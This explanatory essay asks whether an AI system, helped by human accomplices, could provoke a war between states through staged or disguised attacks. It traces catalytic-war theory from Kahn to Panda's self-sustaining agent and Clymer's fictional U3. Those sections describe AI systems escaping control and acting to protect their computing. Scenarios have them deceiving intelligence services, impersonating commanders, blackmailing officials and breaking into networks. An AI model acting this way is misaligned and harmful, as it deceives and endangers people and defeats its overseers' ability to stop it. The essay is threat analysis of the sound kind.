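# Could an AI system and human accomplices start a war with staged or disguised attacks?

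## The hypothesis and the idea of catalytic war behind it

Catalytic war is a war between two states that a third party deliberately provokes. American strategists took up the idea around 1960, when they feared that a small nuclear power might provoke a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. The name comes from chemistry, where a small amount of a catalyst speeds up a reaction without being changed itself. Later writers considered terrorist groups as the third party, and some have recently asked what artificial intelligence (AI) adds. Most of them treat AI as a tool for human plotters. In a newer and more speculative proposal, the AI system itself is the plotter.

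In the hypothesis, A and B are rival states that already expect the worst of each other. C is an advanced AI system that acts against its developers' intentions and that they cannot reliably stop, a situation known as loss of control. A crisis between A and B would serve C's goals better than peace. With help from people, only some of whom know they are serving C, it arranges a staged or disguised attack. A staged attack is faked or carried out for show so that someone else takes the blame. A disguised attack, or false-flag attack in older usage, is a real one whose perpetrator stays hidden or looks like someone else. State A then blames B and strikes back. B, which did nothing, sees the strike as unprovoked and retaliates, and the two are at war before anyone has identified C.

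The instigator is the party that wants the crisis, here C. When the instigator is an AI system, "wants" means only that the system selects actions because they lead toward a crisis. Confederates are people who carry out parts of the plan, witting if they do so knowingly and unwitting if they do not. Some of the false evidence may be synthetic media, which are AI-generated images, audio, video or documents, including deepfakes. Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack, and with what confidence. Herbert Lin points out in *Escalation Dynamics and Conflict Termination in Cyberspace* (2012) that even investigators who draw on every kind of intelligence reach a judgment rather than certain proof. Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, up to and including nuclear use. A catalytic war does not have to involve nuclear weapons, but most of the literature concerns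 nuclear-armed states.

### From small nuclear powers to terrorists

The American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn (1960) listed five ways a war between the superpowers could start, roughly from most to least likely: accident, contests of nerve in which each side commits itself to not backing down, calculation, escalation, and catalytic war. Kahn thought even accidental war improbable. He said it would be hard to convince him that the chance was above one in ten a year, and that nobody could estimate it realistically.

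In the strategists' usual scenario, a country ranked third, fourth or fifth in the world would move up two places by getting the top two to destroy each other. Kahn doubted this for two reasons. The plan would be so risky for the plotting state that he found it hard to believe any government could adopt it and carry it out. More important, he thought the United States and the Soviet Union would probably build forces that reacted slowly, with many stopping points before a decision for all-out war, which would make it much harder for an outsider to start one. He did not rule out that a third party could do so if it tried hard enough and had a large enough capability.

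Kahn took desperate states more seriously than ambitious ones as possible instigators. India, losing a war against China, might try by any available means to induce the United States to strike China and Russia. China, hard pressed over Taiwan, might tell the Soviets that it was going to attack the United States the next day and that they might as well join in, since the Americans would hit them regardless. In the Chinese example, the instigator announces its plan openly. Kahn was also willing to extend the term "catalytic war" to any use of military or diplomatic power that embroils larger nations. On that reading, Serbia and Austria set off the First World War as a catalytic war. That definition covers almost any local quarrel that drew in the great powers. The AI hypothesis concerns a narrower case, in which the third party acts on purpose and conceals its role.

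Two years later, Kobe (1962) formalized the idea in *A theory of catalytic war*. According to Peter Hayes's *Non-State Terrorism and Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2018), Kobe derived matrices, or tables of values, for each country, covering suspicion, retaliation, destruction, casualties and the utility of a catalytic war. Judging by the matrices' names, the reasoning seems to run from whom an attacked country suspects to whom it hits, what that destroys, and whether the instigator gains by it. Anna Péczeli, in *How do non-state entities taking actions in a crisis or conflict impact...* (2023), credits Kobe with introducing the concept, although Kahn had already used the term.

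Hayes writes that the small power American strategists had in mind was China. Allies could be instigators too. In the mid-1960s, Time's essay *Nuclear Proliferation* ranked a "catalytic" or "secondary trigger" attack as the most serious threat. In such an attack, a smaller power launches a nuclear strike to force a bigger one to come to its defence. The French had raised this possibility to justify their nuclear force. The same essay described a new novel, *Commander-1*, in which China secretly sets off bombs in New York, Moscow and other places, and the United States and Russia destroy each other, each assuming the other is guilty. An ally that drags in its patron relies on the patron's commitment and can succeed even if everyone knows who fired, whereas the plot in the novel works only as long as nobody knows who set off the bombs.

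The fear of a Chinese plot did not last. Hayes attributes this to both superpowers' ability to devastate China, which meant that China could not expect to stay out of a war it had caused. Péczeli adds that better early-warning systems and direct communication between Washington and Moscow made such a plot very difficult to carry out. According to Hayes, the worry returned at the end of the Cold War, when the Soviet collapse suddenly left several states with nuclear weapons and India, Pakistan and North Korea built nuclear forces of their own.

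The threat of retaliation can deter an instigator that has a country to lose. Péczeli writes that from the mid-1970s the concern widened to groups without a country, some of which might prefer chaos and care little for their own survival. American intelligence agencies nevertheless rated the danger of nuclear terrorism as low, because they thought mass killing would lose terrorists public sympathy. That argument mostly held until the 1990s and the rise of al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, both of which seemed intent on mass casualties. In 2010 the strategic-studies scholar Robert Ayson concluded, in a passage that Hayes quotes, that it was "just possible" for a terrorist attack, especially a nuclear one, to start a chain of events ending in a massive nuclear exchange between states. His claim also covers attacks that lead to a war the attackers never intended, which are not catalytic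 war in the strict sense.

In most of these accounts the instigator needed a bomb, or at least nuclear material, but in Lin's it did not. Writing about conflict in computer networks, Lin listed catalytic escalation alongside the deliberate, inadvertent and accidental kinds, and described it in three steps. C acts against A in a way that is not traced to C and appears to come from B, A reacts against B, and B believes it is the target of an unprovoked attack. Lin thought the anonymity of cyber operations may make this easier than it is with physical force. Johnson (2021) extended the discussion to AI in *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*. Johnson acknowledged that many considered the Cold War concept unworkable, but argued that digital technology was making it a more accessible and plausible course for a non-state group than acquiring a nuclear weapon.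 In a summary of the article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Johnson also granted that no catalytic nuclear war has ever occurred. That absence is weak evidence about a new kind of instigator, but it means there is no completed case from which to judge the risk.

### False alarms, armed machines and pretexts

A false alarm has no instigator. Kahn discusses the flock of geese or the meteor that a radar operator might mistake for bombers or a missile, and he classes these cases as accidental war. The economist Thomas Schelling objected to that phrase in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), arguing that war is caused by decisions, not accidents. On that view, accidents, false alarms and third-party "mischief" are all things that can precipitate a hurried and frightened decision. A false alarm and a staged attack may look the same to the leader who has to decide, and some of the same precautions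 help against both, above all forces that can survive a first strike and so need not be launched immediately. But an instigator can choose the worst week of a crisis, supply corroborating evidence and try again after a failure. Safeguards that have coped with random error may therefore do worse against a deliberate plan.

James Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, describes a case that falls between the two. A third party carries out a cyber operation against one state's nuclear forces or command systems, and that state, in the middle of a confrontation, mistakenly blames its opponent. The third party may have thought the operation relatively harmless. An AI system could cause a crisis in this way while pursuing an unrelated purpose. The crisis would be dangerous, but it would be an accident rather than a catalytic war because the AI system would not have intended it.

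Much of the worry about AI and nuclear weapons is that machines will have some authority over the weapons. Johnson's summary for the Modern War Institute treats this as a separate danger, warning that greater automation of nuclear command and control, together with interference by hackers, will probably raise the risk of accidental nuclear war, and that operators may trust the software too much. The hypothesis requires none of these conditions. C may have no access to any weapon, while the leaders of A keep full control of theirs and use them because they believe something false. The usual safeguard against armed machines, a rule that only a human may order a launch, would not prevent this, because the instigator is trying to influence the human's decision.

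A state may also use a pretext, faking an attack on itself to justify a war it has already decided on, as Germany did at Gleiwitz in 1939 before it invaded Poland. In Kahn's scheme, this would be war by calculation. The government that orders the fake knows who carried it out and has to deceive its own citizens, its allies and neutral countries. A provocation by a third party has to deceive the leaders themselves and give them a reason for war that they did not have before.

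Successful historical pretexts are evidence that people can stage an attack, that others will take part, and that the public may believe it for a time, but not that an outsider can push an unwilling government into war. The distinction may be less clear in real cases, because a government that partly wants a war may accept an outsider's evidence without much checking. The instigator then only has to supply the excuse.

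### AI as instrument and AI as instigator

In Johnson's scenarios for the Modern War Institute, people play the role of C. In one, a state hires hackers to release a deepfake of a rival's commanders plotting a first strike on another country. In another, a non-state group deceives two states at once, so that each blames the other. AI makes the forgery or the intrusion easier, but people want the war and would want it even without AI. In *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, Ankit Panda (2026) proposes that C could instead be a self-sustaining AI agent, a system that earns the money for its own computing and keeps running without a human owner.

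It can be hard to tell whether a human or an AI system is the instigator. Suppose that someone instructs an AI system to protect a company's servers from regulators, and the system decides to do this by causing an international crisis. By the definition used here, the system is the instigator because nobody else wanted the crisis, and the person who gave the instruction may be only an unwitting confederate. The distinction affects the remedy, because police, intelligence services and threats of punishment can all be used against a human plotter, while stopping an AI instigator depends much more on whether its developers, or whoever runs the computers it uses, can notice what it is doing and intervene.

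### Four conditions

The hypothesis requires four conditions to hold in the same episode: an AI system has a motive and the independence to act on it, people help it, the disguise lasts until leaders decide how to respond, and they respond with force. Doubt about any one condition makes the whole less likely. But the conditions are linked, since a system that could recruit people unnoticed would probably also be good at forging evidence.

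Kahn argued that no government would accept the risk. His argument assumes an instigator with a population and a territory, and an AI system has neither. It still partly applies, because such a system would depend on data centres, electricity and people to maintain them, all of which a nuclear war could destroy. Even a system with a motive would need to be able to pursue a plan, perhaps over weeks, without the people responsible for it noticing.

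Cold War writing on catalytic war hardly discusses human accomplices, because a state can give orders to its own soldiers and agents. An AI system has to hire, persuade or deceive people to do whatever it cannot do through a network. The amount of help it needs depends on the kind of attack. Péczeli considers disinformation much easier for non-state groups to use than intrusion into heavily protected nuclear systems, and a scheme that relied on forged evidence alone might need very few accomplices.

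An imperfect disguise can be enough, because it only has to hold until A's leaders commit themselves. Lin writes that mistaken attribution is more likely when an intrusion calls for a rapid response and so prevents a thorough investigation. Schelling had made a related argument about missiles and bombers. A country whose forces are reasonably safe from surprise attack can wait for better evidence, he argued, while one that believes speed is critical is under terrible pressure to act on what it has. A forgery could therefore succeed against a country that believes it must act quickly, even if it would fail against one that can wait.

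Leaders can also be fooled and still not fight. In 2016, as Johnson recounts, a website published a false report that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister made a thinly veiled threat in reply, reminding Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear-armed state too. Israel's defence ministry then exposed the report as fiction, and no military action followed. Even a retaliatory strike would not yet be a war. B would have to strike back, and the fighting would have to escalate faster than the two governments could find out what had happened.

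## The view that an AI system could itself be the instigator

Two writers have described in some detail how an AI system might start a war between states for its own purposes. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, did so in a short story in early 2025. Ankit Panda, who writes the nuclear-policy newsletter Nukesletter, argued in a September 2026 post that it could happen, and his scenario requires less capable technology than Clymer's. Panda subtitled the post "Humor me for a second", although he called the danger a plausible near-term problem in its title.

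### An AI agent in the place of C

Panda's definition of catalytic war is a little wider than the Cold War one. It includes cases where a third party deliberately worsens an existing crisis, and cases where the third party wants only a crisis, for example because a nuclear-armed patron would then take its side in some other dispute. The definition doesn't require the third party, C, to be human, so Panda first puts an AI agent or a collective of agents in that role.

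Panda has a self-sustaining agent in mind, and links to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper from the National University of Singapore and the University of California, Berkeley. *Self-Sovereign Agent* describes an agent that rents new machines as it needs them, so it survives the loss of any one host. Because such an agent pays for its own computing, Panda considers it far harder to shut down than a system that exists only in a developer's known computing cluster.

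In March 2026 the paper cited existing parts of such a system. With little human guidance, agents at the AI company Anthropic had written a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Users had begun trying out agents for trading and freelance work. Panda wrote only that a plausible example of the complete system was probably getting closer.

Others are more certain that self-sustaining AI agents will arrive. *On the Loose*, an essay in the technology-policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, calls them inevitable for two reasons. Nobody can impose good alignment, meaning goals that match what people intend, on every AI company in the world, and some people, a few of them wealthy, have told the essay's author that they intend to release such agents on purpose. The essay does not count the agents that broke out of an OpenAI test in 2026 as self-sustaining, because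 they kept running on the company's own computers and staff could have switched them off.

The same essay also gives a reason to doubt that there will be many such agents. Large language models are expensive to run, and if many agents compete for online piecework, the price of that work may fall until it barely covers their computing costs. Self-sustaining agents might then be rare or short-lived. Panda's argument could still hold in principle, since a single agent would be enough to open the new route to war. But an agent that struggles to pay for its servers has little to spend on provoking a crisis.

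C need not touch a nuclear system, so Panda distinguishes the hypothesis from failures inside nuclear forces, such as a badly built North Korean system that retaliates automatically when it should not. The examples in the post fall into three types: violence the agent pays people to commit, false evidence that reaches a government, and a cyberattack that one state blames on the other. Any of these could also draw in a nuclear-armed state that has promised to defend an ally, much as French strategists once proposed to draw in the United States.

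One of Panda's examples is an agent that probes sensitive networks for its own reasons and so makes attribution harder during a crisis. This is closer to the third-party accident that Acton described, and it may be the more likely danger because it requires no plan.

### Why a crisis could be useful to a system with no interest in war

Panda concedes that reasonably well-aligned agents should not set out to cause a nuclear war, and so focuses on goals that sound harmless, such as obtaining as much computing power as possible or competing with other self-sustaining agents. In Panda's example, two nuclear-armed states, A and B, are competing to regulate advanced AI and the computing it runs on. Their efforts begin to affect infrastructure that an AI agent, C, relies on. C may then find a crisis between A and B useful for achieving its goal, whatever that goal is.

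Researchers use the term instrumental reasoning for adopting an intermediate aim because it helps with almost any other aim. Without mentioning war, *On the Loose* argues that an agent with a long-term objective may find it rational to protect its computing, money, credentials and copies of itself, because losing them would frustrate the objective. The agent need not be conscious or hostile. Panda adds that the threat to an agent's computing may come from governments, and that governments have rivals who can be turned against them.

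Panda does not say how a crisis would protect the servers. Presumably officials who had been pursuing ownerless agents would turn their attention to the rival state, and two governments that might have shut such agents down together would stop cooperating. But a crisis could also endanger the servers, because a government preparing for war might take control of data centres or restrict the networks that connect them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) mentions that states in an AI race could strike each other's data centres, though it says it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. In Clymer's story, Chinese data centres are among the targets as soon as the war begins.

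A simple calculation shows when the motive would exist. Let *p* be the chance that C loses its computing to regulators if there is no crisis, and *q* the smaller chance that it does so during one. Let *w* be the chance that the crisis turns into a war that destroys the computing anyway. Provoking the crisis lowers C's total risk only if

q + (1 − q)w < p.

With invented figures of 50% for *p*, 20% for *q* and 10% for *w*, the left side is 28%, well below 50%, so the crisis is in C's interest. If *w* rises to 40%, the left side is 52% and the crisis is no longer in C's interest. The same is true if *q* and *w* keep their original values but regulators were only 25% likely to act in the first place. C therefore has this motive only if it faces a serious threat of shutdown and expects the crisis to stay limited. The comparison also assumes that the only alternative is to do nothing. A system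 that could comply with the new rules, or buy computing in a third country, would have easier ways to keep operating.

An agent that can move freely among many computing providers is hard to stop, but it also has little to fear from any one regulator, and so has less motive to start a war. An agent that depends on a single data centre has much more to fear, but the data centre's owner can switch it off. Panda's scenario is most plausible for an agent between these extremes, or in a world where the major powers move against all such agents at once. *On the Loose* opposes a complete ban, arguing that it would shut these agents out of lawful work and push them towards crime. By the same reasoning, an agent with a lawful income would have something to lose from a war, provided that it responds to incentives as the essay assumes.

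The limited motive weakens Kahn's objection that the plan is too risky for any government to adopt. An agent aiming only at a crisis might accept a risk of nuclear war because it had underestimated *w*, and governments in past crises have also misjudged how far a confrontation would go. If war followed, C would have caused it by miscalculation, after starting the crisis deliberately.

### If someone detects the agent

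On the usual account of catalytic war, exposing the instigator, C, ends the danger. Panda doubts that this holds when C is an AI agent. Late in a crisis, without conclusive attribution, state A might detect the agent and still believe, "under duress and fear", that state B controls it. A would then blame B even though investigators had found the real attacker.

This is the most original part of the argument, and it is somewhat persuasive. Software has no nationality, and governments are used to finding a rival's intelligence service behind hackers who claim to be independent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that policymakers will dismiss warnings about advanced AI as science fiction because concrete evidence is lacking, and will therefore underestimate the risk of rogue AI. Leaders who think an AI system cannot act on its own will naturally look for a government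 behind it.

They may be less inclined to think so now that Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, and many others have reported that AI systems broke into other companies' networks during tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. If B says that nobody ordered the attack, A's advisers can point to these precedents. But B would say the same if it were guilty, so A can learn very little from the denial alone. A would need technical evidence about who paid for the agent's computing and who gave it instructions, and a joint investigation could take longer than the crisis allows.

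Panda notes that one of the false-evidence examples assumes that A's analysts are not using AI agents about as capable as C, since such agents might spot the fabrication. Panda also leaves open whether the 2026 incidents show misalignment, and accepts that each scenario's plausibility is debatable and depends on assumptions about alignment, infrastructure and other factors. The post gives no probability for any of the scenarios, and its modest claim that the possibility "deserves theoretical consideration" is fair on the reasoning given.

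### Clymer's war between the United States and China

Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* tells the story of U3, a fictional AI system that escapes the control of the American company that built it. Clymer presents the story as one of the most devastating futures that he finds "disturbingly plausible", not as a prediction, and says he does not expect AI progress to be so fast or so hard to tame. Partway through, he admits how hard it is for a 22-year-old programmer to write a convincing superhuman adversary, and warns that his guesses are probably wildly off.

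The war in Clymer's scenario depends on very large assumptions about U3's capabilities. By the time it starts, U3 works at roughly 1,000 times the speed of a human expert, and copies of it run in data centres in the United States, China, Russia and Israel. It earns its own money from remote jobs, financial trades and scams, and controls the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips that no government knows about. It monitors the intelligence services of both sides in the coming war, and can break into military communication channels that human specialists penetrate only occasionally. Clymer assumes these abilities, without arguing for each one, and asks what might follow.

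U3 wants a war between the two strongest powers because it would use up their weapons before U3 moves openly against humanity. U3 expects to win, but the surviving armed forces could still do it serious damage.

The plot begins with several weeks of false intelligence. The CIA becomes confident that China will invade Taiwan in three months, while Chinese leaders learn of a supposed American plan to strike their AI supply chains. The deceptions reinforce each other, because the United States has been sending more forces to the Pacific and producing more munitions, which Chinese leaders see as confirmation of the planned strike. U3 then impersonates an American commander and orders a US warship to attack a Chinese base. The ship's officer believes the order is valid and carries it out, and China hits the ship in return.

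An American ship really did fire the missiles, and China correctly identified it, but the source of the order stayed hidden. By the definitions used here, this was therefore not quite a disguised attack. Accurately attributing the missiles would not have prevented the war, and might have helped to start it. The people who most needed to know the truth were in Washington, where the government could at least have established that nobody had authorised the strike.

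The president in Clymer's story knows that something has gone wrong. The strike surprises him, and he cannot tell whether it is a disaster or a stroke of luck. But he does not want to admit a mistake to voters, he sees a chance to set back a rival, and the AI system has led him to believe, falsely, that China is about to invade Taiwan anyway. Congress authorises force despite confusion and suspicion about what happened. Although the AI system causes the incident, the president makes the decision to go to war, so the story is closer than it first appears to the old case of a government that finds a pretext convenient.

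Within two weeks, both countries have spent most of their conventional long-range missiles. U3 had hoped for a full nuclear war, but national security officials are suspicious of how the fighting began, and nuclear use looks less and less likely. Clymer gives U3 nearly every other ability, but not the ability to control escalation to the end. The story does not explain why the officials' suspicion prevented a nuclear exchange but did not bring about an earlier ceasefire. Clymer set the start of the war in July 2026, and no such war began that month.

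### What the two versions require

Panda's agent has the more believable motive, because many different goals could lead an AI to protect a supply of computing. U3's aim of defeating humanity is much more specific, and makes sense only if the reader accepts a long chain of earlier events. But U3 has a clear reason to want a war, whereas Panda's agent benefits from a crisis only under the conditions worked out above. A war that destroyed power stations and data centres would be a failure for Panda's agent, while U3 can withstand one because it has prepared its own bases and equipment.

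The scenarios differ even more in the capabilities they require. Panda's agent has to earn money, communicate with people, produce convincing falsehoods and carry out cyberattacks, and Panda thinks existing systems have already crossed important thresholds. Clymer's U3 has to deceive two intelligence services at once for weeks. Panda's lower requirements make an attempt easier to imagine, but they do little to show that it would succeed against governments with large intelligence staffs and their own AI systems. Success is believable in Clymer's story only because the story assumes an ability that no one has demonstrated.

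Neither version requires its human helpers to want the war or to know that an AI system is behind it. Panda's agent might pay criminal groups or militias, who would know that they were committing violence but might not know for whom. Journalists and analysts who passed on its false evidence would be acting in good faith. Most of the people who help U3 also do so unwittingly. It blackmails some Chinese officials, but otherwise relies on people doing their normal work: an assistant who prepares a memo on request, an informant who steals it, and an officer who checks the authentication codes and finds them valid.

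Hiring people to commit violence takes less technical skill, but they can be caught, talk to the police or ask for more money. U3's unwitting helpers have nothing to confess, but reaching them requires access inside two governments. A less capable system would probably depend more on paid accomplices and so be easier to expose.

Panda and Clymer also disagree about how officials would react if they suspected manipulation. Panda argues that a frightened government may blame its rival and become more dangerous. In Clymer's account, officials hold back from using nuclear weapons. Either reaction seems possible. The outcome may depend on whether officials already take seriously the possibility that an AI system acted alone, and on whether they have time to check it.

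### Whether the idea was new

Panda had not seen the idea elsewhere and thought the post "might well be the first" to put it forward. It was not the first to describe AI systems setting nuclear powers against each other. Clymer's story, which appeared about a year and a half earlier, contains a third party, a deliberate plot, a concealed role and even the hope of nuclear war, although Clymer does not call it catalytic war.

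Other works came close to this view. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a story in which a robotics company's human executives instigate a secret attack on their own government's computers, partly to make the country more willing to fight a foreign adversary. The government traces the attack to them and turns its forces on the company, which sets off conflicts between companies and governments around the world. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that a rogue AI could become a new class of threat actor, and observes that traditional defence planning considers only human adversaries, state or non-state. This is close to Panda's point that C need not be human, though the paper warns that AI could threaten the United States directly, not that it could provoke war between others.

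Panda's contribution was to connect two literatures by applying the theory of catalytic war to self-sustaining agents. The post replaces the superhuman conspirator with a system that might only be protecting its computing resources, and suggests that detection could make matters worse. Three months earlier, AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) had criticized researchers and policymakers for fixating on the fear of AI launching nuclear weapons and neglecting more realistic threats. Panda's hypothesis involves both of the actors that title contrasts, since humans order the launch for a reason an AI system has given them.

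The idea that AI agents may escape human control has gained support since then. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, subtitled its report *Sovereign Agents* "The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control". It is harder to find support for the further claim that such an agent might deliberately provoke a war. In *‘Self-Healing’ Nuclear Command and Control Systems and AI Agents*, Panda (2026) thanks Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, for referring to the September post in a speech at the Arms Control Association.

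Shanahan's reference does not amount to an endorsement, and his main message was broader. Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, said that the most consequential risks might come from AI that changes the information around commanders, speeds up their decisions, shapes what they believe and increasingly acts in the world "on our behalf", rather than from giving AI authority over nuclear weapons. In 2024, presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, which Shanahan called an important starting point. Panda's agent could cause a crisis without violating that agreement, but it would be acting on nobody's behalf, whereas the AI systems in Shanahan's warning still work for people.

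## The view that people will be the instigators and AI their instrument

Most writers who connect AI with catalytic war expect people to be the instigators. Governments, armed groups and companies already have reasons to set their rivals against each other, and on this view AI gives them a cheaper and more convincing way to do it. Byman, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfakes and International Conflict*, point out that deceit has always been part of wartime communication, but they consider it new that nearly any party to a conflict can produce realistic fake audio, video and text of the other side's political and military leaders.

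### Johnson's account

James Johnson's 2021 article on catalytic nuclear war develops this view in the most detail. His instigators are terrorists, criminals and groups that act on a state's behalf. He asks what technology allows them to do and leaves their motives aside. His definition of catalytic war, like Panda's, includes worsening an existing conflict. It also covers simulating an attack, for example with a false alert, so that a state believes it must strike first. He classes the resulting war as accidental, even though the third party acted on purpose, because neither government has made a deliberate and properly informed decision to use nuclear weapons.

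Johnson argues that more groups can now deceive a nuclear-armed state, that its leaders have less time to check what they are told, and that they tend to believe the worst in a crisis.

Attacking the computer networks that control nuclear weapons takes a lot of expertise and preparation, which Johnson thinks puts it beyond opportunistic or less sophisticated groups. He expects AI to lower that barrier, mainly by helping them distort the information that surrounds leaders. This is less direct than breaking into the networks, and it gives people more chance to notice the falsehood before it does harm. Johnson adds that an instigator now has more rivalries to exploit than during the Cold War. He names the United States' rivalries with Russia, China and North Korea, India's with Pakistan, and perhaps India's with China.

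Johnson reports that operators at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, have less than three minutes to assess and confirm the first signs of one. Neighbours such as India and Pakistan would probably be under even more time pressure. More data does not necessarily help, because someone has to decide which data to trust, and the US Navy has reported that its systems already collect more than it can handle.

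Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) are less pessimistic on this point in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*. They argue that well-used automation can give leaders more time in a crisis by processing information quickly, but if used badly it could make warning systems harder to understand and tempt operators to rely on it instead of their own judgement. Whether AI shortens or lengthens the time for checking therefore depends partly on choices governments make long before a crisis.

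The last part of Johnson's mechanism is people's tendency to fit ambiguous information to what they already believe. In a crisis, this can make a routine troop movement look like preparation for an attack. Johnson cites research suggesting that existing beliefs, more than gullibility, determine whether the public accepts a fake. If so, even an easily debunked fake can succeed. A terrorist group could also falsely claim that its victim's rival had approved an attack, and Johnson expects that the rival's denials "would fall on deaf ears".

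In one of Johnson's scenarios, a state discovers a swarm of small drones over its territory, reasons that no group could have such technology without a government's backing, and blames its rival. The inference is correct, because the group is working for the rival. But if AI spreads advanced capabilities as widely as he expects, sophisticated technology will become less reliable evidence that a state was behind an attack.

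Johnson's scenarios show how a war could follow from a deception, but they give little idea of how likely that is. All of them assume that two nuclear-armed rivals are already in a crisis or a period of tension, that the parties have unequal information, and that the operation is technically feasible. Johnson says a threat assessment must consider how likely it is that a third party can carry out a deception and how likely the deception is to lead to escalation, but he estimates neither. He ends by recommending wargames to test how people would respond. In his shorter version for the Modern War Institute, he also says a plot might fail because software exposes the false information in time or because the accused state reassures its rival through a back channel.

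Johnson's prediction that non-state groups will "inevitably" try to provoke a nuclear confrontation through social media is less well supported. He bases it on incidents such as one in 2017, when fake alerts ordered American military personnel to leave the Korean Peninsula. An evacuation might well have alarmed North Korea, but Johnson does not show that whoever sent the alerts wanted a war.

### The false story that reached Pakistan's defence minister

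Johnson's main modern example, the false report in 2016 of an Israeli nuclear threat against Pakistan, did not depend on AI. On 20 December, the website AWDnews claimed that Israel would attack if Pakistan sent ground troops into Syria. There were good reasons to doubt the report. The Express Tribune's *Khawaja Asif directs nuclear threat at Israel after reading fake news* notes that AWDnews's headline contained errors, the story named a former minister, and the site had earlier reported that Clinton was staging a military coup against Trump.

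Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, posted his warning to Israel on Twitter three days later. The Israeli defence ministry denied the story there, and Asif deleted his tweet, according to *Fake News, Real Consequences*, an article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. The article raises concern about a similar incident during a diplomatic crisis.

Nearly two years passed before Reuters' *How Iran spreads disinformation around the world* (2018) connected AWDnews to a network of more than 70 websites that promoted Iranian propaganda in 15 countries. Reuters could not determine whether the Iranian government ran the network. Asif, who had left Pakistan's government by then, learned of the Iranian connection only when Reuters contacted him. He called the affair "a learning experience" and said anyone could now produce fake news.

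The case shows that a crude forgery on an obscure website can provoke a nuclear warning from a senior minister, but it is much weaker evidence that a forgery can cause a war. Pakistan and Israel were not in a confrontation, and nothing in Reuters' account suggests that the website's operators wanted one. The network regularly published material hostile to Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and this may have been another such story that the minister happened to see.

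Israel could also correct the story without knowing who had written it, because it only had to deny that anyone had made the threat. When an instigator fakes a statement, the supposed speaker can disown it, but a denial after a real explosion does not settle who was responsible.

AI did play a part in a similar episode in June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran. An AI-generated video showed an Iranian general claiming that Pakistan had promised to retaliate against Israel with nuclear weapons on Iran's behalf. According to Dawn's *Disinfo on nuclear backing for Iran swiftly dispelled*, the clip went viral, but viewers soon noticed a watermark from the software that made it. Asif, once again defence minister, this time responded that Pakistan's nuclear weapons were for its own defence.

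In The Media Line's *Pakistan Denies Rumors of Nuclear Strike Against Israel*, an unnamed Pakistani security official accused Indian social media activists of spreading false claims to drag Pakistan into a war. If true, this was an attempt at catalytic war or something close to it, but the official was accusing people from a country that Pakistan had recently fought.

### Deepfakes and nuclear decisions

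Erin Dumbacher's Foreign Affairs essay *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025) is about what might happen if a forgery deceived someone who can order a nuclear launch. It deals mostly with the US president, who by law need not consult anyone before using nuclear weapons. An American intercontinental missile can reach its target within half an hour and cannot be recalled.

Dumbacher worries that an AI system interpreting early-warning data could, without any instigator, report an attack that is not happening. People with an average knowledge of AI tend to defer to such systems. Dumbacher's other worry is that a deepfake spreads through ordinary media. When American sensors detect a possible attack, officials try to verify it with both classified and unclassified sources, which may include foreign leaders' recent statements, social media and foreign news. A deepfake in those sources could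 seem to confirm a false alarm.

A deepfake could also reach the president directly. Dumbacher notes that Donald Trump sees deepfakes on his phone and sometimes reposts them, and that policymakers may trust what they see on their own devices more than an intelligence assessment.

The most plausible examples in the essay begin with a real event. After watching a deepfake, a leader might mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an offensive, or a Chinese live-fire exercise for an attack on an American ally. Satellites would show real military activity, and the deepfake would only have to supply the wrong explanation for it. Officials could more easily dismiss a video of an attack that no sensor had detected. The president can also wait until after an enemy nuclear weapon has struck. Dumbacher argues that accuracy should take precedence over speed because American forces could still retaliate.

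Someone has already used AI to imitate US Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice and seek information from his counterparts, according to Muhammad Ali Baig, a researcher at the Centre for International Strategic Studies in Islamabad. Baig warns that officials with access to nuclear controls could be targets too. An impostor could use the same method to try to push a government into war, though that would be much harder than getting a foreign minister to share information.

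Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* covers an August 2026 speech by Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command. Bradley said that hostile groups with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. His staff had played pranks with deepfakes that he thought an outsider probably could not have recognised. He also expects AI agents to attack the data that American forces depend on.

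The headline goes further than Bradley's quoted words. He worried that doubt about what is true would make it harder for the United States to unite people behind deterring or defending against an adversary. That could make a large war more likely by weakening deterrence, even if no one tricked two states into fighting.

Dumbacher mainly fears that leaders will believe a forgery, while Bradley mainly fears that they will stop believing anything. Leaders who distrust every video are harder for an instigator to fool with one. But they may also distrust a truthful denial, which would help the instigator. A denial ended the exchange between Pakistan and Israel. If Asif had suspected that the Israeli ministry's tweets were fake too, he would have needed another way to check, and in a real crisis he might not have had time.

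### A company that attacks its own government

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman make a robotics company the instigator. Foreign drones spy on the company, apparently to steal trade secrets. The company destroys them and then, without permission, attacks drone facilities in the foreign country. The company's own government sends law enforcement to bring it under control. The executives, who fear for their lives and freedom, respond with a secret cyberattack on the government. The attack also distracts from what they have done. Critch and Tsimerman do not say whom the government is supposed to blame, but the plan makes most sense if the government suspects the foreign country.

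The disguise fails, and during the wars between companies and governments that follow, one company releases a pathogen that kills most of humanity.

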